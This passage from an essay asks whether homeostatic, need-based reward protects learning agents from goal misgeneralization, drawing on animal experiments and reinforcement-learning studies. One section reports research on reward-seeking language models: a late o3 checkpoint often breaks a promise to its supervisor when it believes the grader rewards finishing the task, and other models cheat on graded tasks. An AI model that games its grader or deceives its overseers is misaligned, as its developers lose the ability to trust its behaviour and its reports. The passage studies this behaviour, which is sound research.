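So far K has been the true effect of an outcome on the body, but an animal usually can't wait to find out what that is. Water takes about ten minutes to start rehydrating a mouse, whereas the dopamine neurons that are thought to signal reward respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain computes reward from an estimate, K̂, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth:

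credited reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by the true K. The paper states that the equivalence holds only as long as K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K, meaning it is right on average. This condition matters more for generalization than anything else in the theory.

Suppose an agent has one variable, with a set-point of 100 and a current state of 80, so its drive is 20. A serving of real food adds 15, and the agent estimates this correctly. The first serving takes the state to 95 and the drive to 5, so the reward is +15. A second serving would take the state to 110 and the drive to 10, so the reward would be −5. The agent therefore eats once and stops, as it should.

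If the agent is now given a sweetener that tastes just like the food but adds nothing, its state doesn't improve. At a state of 80, it still estimates that its drive falls from 20 to 5, for a reward of +15. If it also uses up one unit of energy with each serving, it next estimates a fall from 21 to 6, which is again +15. After ten servings, it has credited itself with 150 units of reward, while its state has dropped to 70 and its drive has risen from 20 to 30.

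If the agent had been rewarded for its actual changes in drive, the ten servings would have earned it a total of −10. No sequence of outcomes could have earned it more than 20, because undiscounted rewards of this kind always add up to the initial drive minus the final drive. Using the estimate instead removes that limit and makes the useless sweetener a better source of reward than real food. Real food earns a reward of 15 again only after the agent has burned 15 units. At one unit per step, that averages about 1 per step, whereas the sweetener earns 15 per step until the agent starves.

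With most learned proxies, the reward is right and only the agent's goal is wrong, but here the proxy is part of the reward itself. The set-point is still 100, the formula is unchanged, and the agent is doing exactly what its reward favours. The agent learns from a check against what it expects sweetness to do, so a proponent who says that it can check every outcome against its needs has to explain which check they mean.

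Whether an estimate is biased also depends on the agent's environment. The weeding robot's estimate of +20 for a red berry was unbiased in its first field and wrong by 30 in its second. So a change of environment can break the condition under which the theorem holds.

Being right on average isn't quite enough. Suppose the setpoint is 100, the agent is at 90, and a food adds exactly 10. If the agent guesses 0 half the time and 20 the other half, its guesses average 10. But either guess leaves the estimated drive at 10, so the agent gets no reward for a food that brings it exactly to the setpoint.

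### Evidence from thirsty and hungry animals

The main experiment Keramati and Gutkin use is McFarland's, published in 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water instead. For one group the water still came by mouth, and these animals soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked less as their thirst went away. For the other group the yellow key sent the same amount of water straight into the stomach through a surgical opening. These animals never switched to the yellow key, although its water would have met their need just as well.

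McFarland also varied the proportion of water delivered by each of the two routes, and the animals stopped after the same total intake. In the model, satiety depends on the true effect K, while learning depends on the estimate K̂, which is zero for water that the animal can't taste. This error is the opposite of the one the sweetener causes, and it could be just as serious, since an animal can stay thirsty beside a working supply of water.

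The finding seems solid for water. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) also reports that attempts to make animals work for fluid delivered only to the stomach have failed. The evidence for food is less clear. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, rats in some studies did press a bar for food delivered to the stomach, but got only about 30% of their normal calories that way. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would go into the stomach, but ran to a place where they could drink it. So food that bypasses the mouth is still rewarding, but only weakly, which suggests that the body has other ways to estimate a food's effect.

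Researchers have also done the reverse in sham drinking experiments, where the water an animal drinks runs out through an opening in its gullet or stomach. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* describes such animals drinking far more than their deficit, many until they seemed fatigued. This is close to the sweetener example, because the water enters the mouth but doesn't reduce the need.

Sweeteners are an old problem for drive-based theories of reward. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull held that reward is the reduction of a drive. Sheffield, Roby and Campbell then showed that a sweet taste with virtually no nutritional value works as a reward, as *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* recounts. Animals may even choose such a taste over food. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, food-restricted rats could work for either saccharin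 or glucose. From the second five-day block onward they preferred saccharin, even as the experimenters raised the glucose concentration.

Keramati and Gutkin defend the drive account by proposing that the animal overestimates how much saccharin will reduce its drive. But the same article on sipping devices mentions a study in which deprived and non-deprived rats pressed at similar rates for saccharin. If the reward were an estimated fall in drive, the non-deprived rats should have pressed less, because they had little drive to reduce. Sweetness may therefore be at least partly rewarding in itself.

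The paper allows for this in its model of overeating, which adds a fixed bonus, independent of drive, for very tasty food. The simulated agents then settle above the set-point. When the drive is the square of the gap, the bonus changes behaviour in exactly the same way as raising the set-point or making the agent overestimate its hunger, so overeating alone doesn't show whether an animal's set-point has changed. But on either explanation of saccharin, the reward that trains the animal no longer matches its need.

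### How far experience corrects the estimate

Animals can learn that a drink's taste was a poor guide to its effect on the body. Grove and colleagues gave mice two flavoured solutions. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other an infusion of salt water. Only one flavour was hydrating, and the mice couldn't tell which from the taste. After three training sessions with each, they strongly preferred the hydrating one. They learned this even when they could drink for only ten minutes, so that most of the effect on the body came after the bottle was gone. When the researchers silenced the mice's dopamine neurons during this later period, the preference didn't develop.

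Similarly, mice that can choose between equally sweet solutions come to prefer the one with sugar within 48 hours, according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* explains that sugar in the gut activates a pathway to the brain that artificial sweeteners don't, although both act on the same receptors on the tongue. This is hard to reconcile with the rats that kept choosing saccharin over glucose. Perhaps the rats found saccharin sweeter, and its taste outweighed what they had learned about its effect.

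Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetite State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, built this kind of correction into the theory. After each drink, their simulated agent moves its estimate part of the way toward the true effect:

new K̂ = old K̂ + ε(K − old K̂)

where ε is a learning rate. They tested it on lithium chloride, which tastes like table salt to a rat but doesn't restore sodium. Rats short of sodium drink both equally readily, and both trigger a burst of dopamine, while potassium chloride does not.

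When the simulated agents could choose between salt and potassium, they learned the true value of a salty taste. When they could choose between salt and lithium, their estimate settled at about half the true value. That is the correct average for a taste that restores sodium half the time, so the estimate was unbiased over the mixture but wrong about both liquids. These agents drank more and took longer to reach their set-point. When the researchers left them only lithium, the estimate fell almost to zero and they mostly stopped drinking it.

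So when an agent can't tell some things apart, learning can make its estimate correct on average for the mix it has met. If the mix changes, the estimate is biased again until the agent relearns it. Relearning is also easier in the simulation, where the agent learns the true effect of each drink immediately, than for a real animal, which has to connect a change in its blood with something it tasted minutes earlier.

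Mixed experience may also affect how much animals eat of foods other than the misleading one. Aoyama and Nagano (2020), in *Effects of Saccharin Consumption on Operant Responding for Sugar Reward*, gave one group of rats yogurt sweetened with saccharin on some days and plain yogurt on others, for three weeks. These rats ate more ordinary chow and gained more weight than rats that had only plain yogurt. One explanation is that sweetness had become a less reliable sign of calories, so sweet food no longer made the rats feel full in the usual way.

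The animal's sense of its current state can also rest on a prediction. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons that promote thirst while animals were sham drinking. The neurons went quiet in proportion to how much the animals drank, and stayed quiet for tens of minutes, even though the animals absorbed no water. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, so the researchers conclude that quick relief from thirst is a learned prediction of rehydration. In the model's terms, experience shapes the animal's reading of H as well as K̂. A sham-drinking animal can therefore earn reward for drinking, and seem less thirsty for a while, without becoming less dehydrated.

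### Where the estimate goes in a robot

Researchers have since extended the theory beyond experiments with rats and levers. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that learn from camera images and control continuous movements, as well as a version that runs on a physical robot. Others have used the theory to model cocaine addiction and to explain the loss of pleasure in depression as a distortion of the drive function. But the review treats taste as an unbiased predictor of a food's effects, so the condition that the theorem needs is still an assumption in most of these extensions.

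An engineer can partly avoid this problem. A robot with a good battery meter can wait until it has digested the berry and take the actual change in energy as its reward. It must then work out which of its recent actions caused the change, but sweeteners give it no reward. Its policy still has to estimate a berry's effect before the robot eats it, although the reward no longer depends on that estimate. A frozen agent will therefore eat the wrong berries under either kind of reward.

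For an agent that keeps learning, the source of its reward matters a great deal. In the second field, a robot that learns from its energy meter loses reward on its first berry and has a chance to change its habits. A robot that computes its reward from colour, and never revises the estimate, gets +20 for every berry until its energy reaches 0.

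## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents, and whether homeostatic reward prevents it

A robot that takes its reward from an accurate energy meter gets the right reward in any field, but it may still learn the wrong goal. The agent in the coin game also had a correct reward, 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, R, which is the reward the agent trains on, from the behavioural objective, R′, which is the reward it appears to maximize. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but pursues an R′ that differs from R.

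Goal misgeneralization differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent still acts capably. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of skill. The agent that skilfully followed a misleading partner scored far below an agent that does nothing, which usually scores about 0 in that environment.

To make "capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a "device" that follows a rule without a goal. If the reward explanation makes the path more probable and the agent still scores badly, its goal has misgeneralized. In a grid world small enough to compute both probabilities, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent rather than a device. For a policy that had memorized one route and got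 lost from a new starting point, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it just memorizes sequences of moves. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward R in training but diverge from it afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns. That depends on the agent's inductive biases, the features of a network and its training method that make some things easier to learn than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that yield reward more often.

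Neither condition depends on where R comes from. A fall in drive can stand in for R as well as a coin can.

### Coins, cheese and keys

A program generated each level of the coin game with different obstacles and enemies, which taught the agent to handle them. The agent learned nothing about coins from this variety because the coin was always in the same place. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in testing, and more randomization helped further.

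An agent trained to find cheese in a maze was harder to correct than the one trained to collect a coin. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese vary within a region around the corner, performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Perhaps this is because going to the corner is still roughly right when the cheese is nearby, whereas going to the end of a level is clearly wrong when the coin is in the middle.

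In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in training indicated whether the goal was yellow things or lines, so the agent's preference for colour came from its inductive biases.

In other agents, shape has tended to matter more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that most had never had to choose between two objects in training. After giving each object a single score for each agent, Brown and Young could predict which object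 the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. So an agent's preferences can be consistent in new conditions without being the ones its designers intended.

An agent can also learn to pursue a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was usually short of keys. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

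Homeostatic reward may not prevent this kind of hoarding, even though a sated agent gets nothing from more food. The agent that hoarded keys learned to pursue them because they led to reward, though the keys themselves never earned any. Food or money could become a goal for a homeostatic agent in the same way.

### Accurate feedback and a wrong goal

The sphere-visiting agent could observe its losses but followed the misleading partner anyway. In training, following the partner had nearly always worked, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do when it didn't. This is a problem for proponents of homeostatic reward, who might reply that these agents had no way to notice their mistakes, while a homeostatic agent can feel its need.

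Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world with monsters. Apples earned the agent a point, collisions with monsters lost it a point, and shields earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it usually destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though it had eaten apples in training and been rewarded for them. An agent trained on games of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters during training, and it stopped seeking out shields once the monsters were gone.

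The tree-harvesting agent made its mistake while it was still learning. It began by moving at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees standing. At that stage, any improvement in chopping brought more reward, and "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" required much the same behaviour. As the agent became good at chopping fast, it changed the environment so that doing so was a bad idea. It eventually learned a sustainable policy of leaving trees alone when six or fewer remained and chopping readily when there were seven or more.

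A homeostatic robot that gets better at finding berries is in a similar position to an animal population that outgrows its food. Its energy level measures how well the last berry fed it but not how many are left. By the time the robot goes hungry, it may have eaten the plants it depends on.

A trained agent also has to judge situations before any reward arrives. In the coin game, the network had a critic, which predicted future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned something different. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, past the spot the critic valued most. A homeostatic agent with this architecture could sense its hunger accurately but have a wrong expectation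 of where relief will come from, and habits that match neither the hunger nor the expectation.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. This complicates the hope of Christov-Moore and colleagues that causal knowledge will let an agent handle new conditions.

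### A hungry agent in a corridor

A hypothetical agent lives in a corridor 21 squares long. Its energy starts at 100, which is also its set-point, and falls by 1 with every step. It begins each trial in the middle, ten steps from either end, and food is always at the right end. A meal refills its energy to 100 and starts the next trial. If its energy reaches 0, it dies permanently. Its reward is the true fall in drive, so it loses 1 for each step and gains 10 for the meal.

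"Go right" and "go to food" produce the same ten steps, the same meal and the same reward throughout training, so more training in this corridor won't distinguish them. "Go right" may well be easier to learn, since it doesn't require the agent to recognize food.

Then the food moves to the left end. A frozen agent that learned "go right" walks to the right-hand wall and pushes against it. Its energy falls steadily, and it starves after 100 steps, 20 steps from the food. The hunger signal is accurate throughout, and the agent correctly receives a reward of −1 per step.

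The agent can sense its energy, but this doesn't help much because severe hunger is itself off-distribution. Its energy never fell below 90 in training, so it never learned what to do at 50. The network will produce some response at that level, but training gives no reason to expect that the agent will search for food.

A continuing learner has about 100 steps to live, and it must relearn in time to leave the right-hand wall by step 79, because crossing the corridor to the food takes 20 steps. The agent can tell from its reward that something is wrong, but not where the food is. A step to the left carries the same penalty of 1 as another push against the wall, so the agent is not rewarded for turning round until it reaches the food. Solms's person in the burning building is better off, because the feeling of suffocation fades as they get closer to fresh air.

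If the learner stopped following its habit as soon as it hit the wall and moved left or right at random, it would need 420 steps on average to reach the other end, but it has only enough energy for 90. For comparison, Brown and Young trained their maze agents for 3 million steps on each goal. An agent that had already learned to search would turn round at the wall and reach the other end with 70 units of energy left, but it would have learned this only if the food had sometimes been missing in training.

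The homeostatic design makes the agent's need one of its inputs and continues feedback after deployment. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for example, simulated agents observe their own internal condition along with their surroundings. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) likewise describes estimates of internal state serving as both the main reward signal and a control on the agent's behaviour. However, the design doesn't change which goals are consistent with the agent's experience in training.

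Having several needs would rule out some simple rules. If the agent also needed water, and the water was always at the left end, "always go right" would kill it during training. But "right when hungry, left when thirsty" would work until the food and water changed places. An observer would find this agent much more convincing because it responds differently to each need.

The corridor is hypothetical, and a search found no real experiment in which researchers train a homeostatic agent with a proxy for its need and then separate the two. The homeostatic classifier of Man and colleagues adapts when the meaning of its inputs changes, but it does so by continuing to learn. The closest existing test of an agent that has stopped learning is probably the sphere-visiting experiment. That agent had no body or set-points, so its failure doesn't prove that a homeostatic agent would fail, but it does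 show that access to an accurate signal isn't enough to prevent goal misgeneralization.

### Hunger as a proxy for reproductive success

Evolution provides an indirect comparison, with hunger as the proxy and reproductive success as the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues treat such proxies as a general feature of hard goals in complex environments, which offer many easier sub-goals. People get hungry several times a day but have children only a few times in their lives, if at all, so hunger guides their behavior much more often.

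Training on a proxy of this kind can earn an agent more of the true reward than training on the true reward itself. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and others, who observed that this often happens when agents have limited experience or computing power. An animal, for example, would probably starve if it had to work out how each meal affected its number of descendants. This is a good argument for giving an agent drives, as long as conditions stay close to those in which the proxy was useful.

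On one reading of the analogy, in which natural selection is the training process, human drives have misgeneralized. An appetite for sugar helped people when ripe fruit was the sweetest food available, but it makes many people ill now that sweets are cheap. Desire and affection are as strong as ever, but contraception has separated them from reproduction, and hardly anyone uses their considerable abilities to have as many descendants as possible. This closely fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. Homeostatic valence would then be an example of the problem its proponents want it to solve.

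On the other reading, the drives are the values worth keeping. A couple who love their adopted child aren't making a mistake, and learning that parental affection evolved because it helped to spread genes gives them no reason to love the child less. Natural selection has no goals, so nothing of value is lost when affection stops serving reproduction.

The two readings rest on the same facts but use different standards to judge them. The second seems right about people, but it doesn't help AI designers much. Designers shape a machine as natural selection shaped people, but unlike natural selection, they want a particular result. If a machine built to weed fields came to value its own energy level the way people value affection, it might have no reason to regret this, but its designers would.

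People also don't endorse their drives just because they have them. Many would keep their affection for their children unchanged but would happily reduce their appetite for sugar. They judge a drive by how it affects their health and their other attachments, and by what they think a good life involves. So even on the second reading, people decide which drives are worth keeping partly on grounds other than the drives themselves.

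### Training on the exceptions

If putting 2% of coins in odd places can correct an agent's goal, designers might simply include enough exceptions in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when this approach is reliable. The corridor example can illustrate their argument if we score a trial 1 when the agent eats and 0 when it starves.

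Suppose the food is at the left end in one training corridor out of 1,000. An agent that always goes right has an average score of 0.999. Real training never reaches perfection, and if it can stop within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this agent. In a world where the food is on the left nine times out of ten, the same agent scores 0.1. In general, if exceptions make up a share α of training and training can stop within ε of the best possible average, it can produce a policy that serves only the proxy whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows only that this is possible. In the coin game, exceptions in 2% of training were enough to make a large difference.

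The proposed remedy is to train against regret, which is the best possible score in a given corridor minus the agent's score. The always-right agent has a regret of 0 when the food is on the right and 1 when it is on the left. An adversary that chooses training corridors to maximize regret will therefore keep putting the food on the left until the agent goes to the food. A second theorem shows that if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score will be within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available corridors.

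In maze experiments, standard training on random levels produced goal misgeneralization. Methods that approximate the adversary produced it less often, especially the more advanced ones, but none reached the ideal in every case.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions, and homeostatic reward helps with the first. The first is that the reward is correct in the exceptional cases, where designers are most likely to have specified it badly. A reward based on the true change in the agent's energy is correct wherever the food is, but one based on an estimated effect might not be. The other assumption is that the exceptional cases can appear in training. The adversary can move the food only within the corridors that its simulator can produce. If nobody thought to include berries that use up more energy than they supply, the robot won't be trained on them and will still die in the second field.

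The stage of training at which an agent meets the exceptions may also matter. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one goal and then on another. The agents kept their preferences for features of the first goal through the second stage, even when those features were no longer related to reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more strongly and learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such goals could considerably change the agent's final preferences.

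These results are also relevant to agents that keep learning. An agent that found food on the right early in training, and later found it in many places, could learn to find food reliably but still keep some attraction to the right. This is an extrapolation, because Brown and Young tested colours and shapes, not positions. But it is a reason to doubt that an internal signal will correct an early mistake just because it keeps operating.

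### When the proxy is the reward itself

More varied training works if it includes cases where the proxy fails, but such cases may be hard to find when the proxy is a high score from an automatic grader. Developers train language models on tasks that these graders score, and a model with information about this scoring can aim for a high score instead of what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model acts the same as one that aims for what its developers intended, as long as the intended behaviour scores well.

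To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

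The models came from different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. As training went on, the model also more often chose the grader's preferred coding style over that of users and developers, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

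It isn't clear how general this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

Putting the coin in the middle of a level penalizes an agent for running to the end, but giving a model a new task with a new grader doesn't penalize it for anticipating the grader, because correct anticipation still earns full marks. More variety might make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, assumes that an AI can do well on each task either by using a skill specific to the task or by reasoning about what will earn reward. Success with a specific skill mainly strengthens that skill, while success with reasoning about reward strengthens a habit that is useful on other tasks too. That habit therefore grows stronger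 relative to the specific skills as the number of different tasks increases.

The result depends on assumptions that the essay calls unrealistic in places. Reasoning about reward must give some advantage on average, it must transfer between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, and improving at a task through either approach must not help with doing it through the other. A commenter also pointed out that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that is useful on many tasks, since arithmetic is too, and nobody objects to a model learning it.

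Researchers have begun to make such arguments more rigorous. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across environments. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success. With reward in place of reproductive success, the equation closely matched the results from a small simulated policy. The reward function was the same in every run and did not depend on the trait, but the trait spread when it was positively correlated with reward and declined when it was negatively correlated.

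Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it far from certain that models will come to pursue reward or anything equivalent, partly because developers can adjust training so that well-behaved models score nearly as well. Cheating also seems to be becoming less common. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in its task 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. These rates don't rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that expected to be checked would also behave well.

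Goals learned from external rewards can also transfer better than proponents of homeostatic values assume, even in models with no needs of their own. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, chosen to encourage traits such as honesty, improved models' behaviour on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

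Bad habits learned in training may transfer less widely than one would fear. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated inventively on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot no less reliably than the ordinary model, unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task with a visible grader.

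If varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, it could help a homeostatic agent. "Do whatever brings energy back to 70" works in every field, while "eat red things" works only in some. A robot trained in enough different fields might therefore learn to pursue a target state of its own body, and its behaviour would then serve its needs in more unfamiliar fields, though it would still have to work out what was edible. This is probably the best argument for expecting homeostatic values to generalize, but it relies mostly on the variety of the training.

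A robot that has learned to put its energy level first in every situation will do so in the strawberry field too, even if the farmer wants something else. Similarly, in the experiment with o3, the late version did what it predicted would earn reward even when its developers wanted something else.

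## Simulated homeostatic agents in changing environments

Nobody seems to have run the corridor experiment, but researchers have put homeostatic agents into worlds that change while the agents are still learning. Proponents can most directly appeal to a result of their own, the homeostatic classifier that Man and colleagues described in a 2022 paper, revised in 2024. They argue that a network can adapt better if the things it looks at can harm it.

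### A network that its own inputs can impair

A classifier network assigns a label to an image. Man and colleagues used two standard collections of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with ten categories. During training, the network predicts a label for an image, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the correct label more likely next time. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Programmers normally choose this rate, and the images don't affect it.

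In the homeostatic version, some digit images raise the network's learning rate and others lower it, and the network can accept or refuse each change. It judges each change by how accurately it classifies recent labelled examples. The digits are a bit like stimulating and sedating plants that an animal has to identify before deciding whether to eat them. A network that misreads a digit may accept a change it should have refused and become a worse learner.

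Man and colleagues created concept shift by swapping labels. After a swap of 3 and 7, for example, every picture of a 3 is labeled 7 and vice versa. In the most informative condition, they made 500 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). With the standard digit collection's 60,000 training images, that would be one swap every 120 images. Each swap involves two of the ten digits, so a given digit would keep its label for about 600 images on average, only about 60 of which would show that digit.

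The experiment compared the homeostatic network with two controls, one of which had a fixed learning rate, across 20 replicates. When the labels never changed, the homeostatic network did slightly worse. At 500 label swaps per epoch, it did far better, while the fixed-rate network fell to near chance (10% for ten labels). The advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. Homeostatic networks also performed well when the swap rate itself varied.

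### Relearning and the learning rate

The weeding robot shows why the learning rate matters so much in this test. Suppose the robot estimates the energy value of red berries and, after digesting each one, moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward that berry's actual value. This fraction is the learning rate. Red berries used to supply 20 units of energy and now use up 10. At a learning rate of 1%, the robot needs 110 berries before its estimate drops below zero, compared with 11 berries at 10%. If the berries switched between these two values every 60 berries, the estimate would never drop below zero at the 1% rate, while a robot learning at 10% would be right most of the time about whether the berries supply energy or use it up.

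The slow robot does better in a stable field. If the value of individual berries varies with a standard deviation of 10, the fast robot's estimate fluctuates by about 2.3 units and the slow robot's by only 0.7. Man and colleagues found this pattern, with a small loss in stable conditions and a large gain in fast-changing ones. Any network that learned faster would probably show it, even without anything resembling a need.

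An ordinary network with a higher fixed learning rate would be the obvious comparison, but Man and colleagues report none. All the networks in their experiment started at 0.005. A programmer might therefore have matched the homeostatic network at 500 swaps per epoch just by raising the fixed rate.

The environments with a varying rate of swapping are better evidence. No single learning rate suits both fast and slow change, so a network that can adjust its own rate should have an advantage there. But Adam, a widely used training method, also adapts the size of each weight's adjustments to the recent history of errors. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their network with Adam, and that they tested only two simple datasets. It would also be useful to compare their network with one that raised its learning rate whenever its recent accuracy fell, but had no digits that could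 help or harm it. If that network did as well, the benefit would come from the adjustable rate, which doesn't require vulnerability.

### A standard that comes with the labels

The homeostatic classifier has no set-point, because its learning rate has no target or healthy range for the network to restore. The best rate depends on how fast the labels are changing. In place of a set-point, the network has accuracy, which depends on labels that the experimenters supply.

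Man and colleagues criticized earlier homeostatic networks for being regulated only "from the outside-in". Their own network differs in that it learns less well after accepting the wrong changes, but the test of whether a change was good still comes from outside. If the experimenters stopped supplying labels, the network could not tell a helpful digit from a harmful one.

This weakens what was probably the best part of the argument from bodily needs, the internal signal that keeps working after deployment. The weeding robot has such a signal in its energy meter, but the classifier has none.

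Label swaps are also an odd test of whether values survive a change, because they reward a network for giving up its old associations quickly. Once the labels for 3 and 7 are swapped, a network that keeps what it learned gets both wrong. Adapting quickly is useful, but it is close to the opposite of carrying a value into new conditions, and the network would adapt just as quickly if someone had swapped the labels maliciously.

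Freezing the homeostatic network would remove its advantage, because the homeostatic feature acts only through the learning rate. After a single swap, a frozen network of either kind would misclassify two of the ten categories, or about a fifth of the images.

A mistake also does much less harm to a classifier than to an animal. The classifier receives the correct label after every error and can go on to the next image. The fourth bad berry kills the weeding robot. To reject that berry, the robot would have to move its estimate more than 30% of the way toward the truth with each berry, and one bad berry in a good field would then easily mislead it.

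### One module for each need

A second group of experiments uses agents with real set-points and several needs at once. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a grid world with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. The agent had an internal level for each resource, with a set-point of 5. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 with every step, so an agent that found one resource and stayed there would slowly run short of the other three. The agent could see only its internal levels and the squares immediately around it.

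They compared two designs. One was a single network rewarded for reducing its combined drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The other had four smaller networks, or modules, each rewarded for reducing the drive for one need. Each module scored the four possible moves, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total score. If the food module gave north a 3 and east a 2, while the water module gave north a 0 and east a 2, the agent would usually go east. Both designs had roughly 1.09 million adjustable weights, so size doesn't explain the modular agent's better performance.

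The modular agent reached stable levels sooner and relied less on random exploration. Designers usually make a new agent act at random for a while so that it discovers things it wouldn't otherwise have tried. The single network improved as this period grew longer, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when one module's need determines what the agent does, the other modules are exposed to the results too, so behavior that is routine for one module serves as exploration for the others.

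This would help the hungry agent in the corridor. Suppose it also needs water, the water is at the left end, and the food has just moved there from the right. When the agent gets thirsty, it will go left and come across the food without having searched for it. It would still have to live long enough to get thirsty and then learn from what it found, but it wouldn't have to move 20 steps at random.

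### An internal level the agent had never experienced

Halfway through a 30,000-step run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the agent's four internal levels at 20, so the agent could no longer change it. The networks had never encountered that value. The sensible response was to ignore that need and attend to the other three.

The modular agents did so, and their other levels stayed steady. The single-network agents' levels were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover in the remaining 15,000 steps. Both kinds of agent were still learning, but the modular agents' steadiness suggests that what they already knew carried over. Unlike the label swaps, this result is evidence that behaviour can continue to serve an unchanged standard in an unfamiliar condition.

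Both designs, however, rewarded the agent for falls in drive, so the difference between them isn't evidence for homeostatic reward. The experiment included no agent with an external reward, such as points for food, so it can't show how much homeostatic reward contributes.

The difference may not be entirely due to the modules either. Dulberg and colleagues used the exponents n = 4 and m = 2, which make each separate drive the square of the gap. A level fixed at 20 is 15 above its set-point, which gives a combined drive of at least 225. Suppose one other level is 1 unit short, the remaining two are at their set-points, and the agent corrects the shortage. The module for that need receives a reward of 1. The single network receives the fall in the combined drive:

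√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

Before the change, the same correction would have given the single network a reward of 1 too. So if the agents' code follows the published formula, the stuck level made the single network's reward for everything else hundreds of times weaker. The best policy hardly changes, but the network has a much weaker signal to learn it from. This is an extreme case of the property that makes food less rewarding to a thirsty animal. Testing a single network rewarded with the sum of the four separate falls would show how much the modules themselves matter, because it would keep the single network's architecture but remove this handicap.

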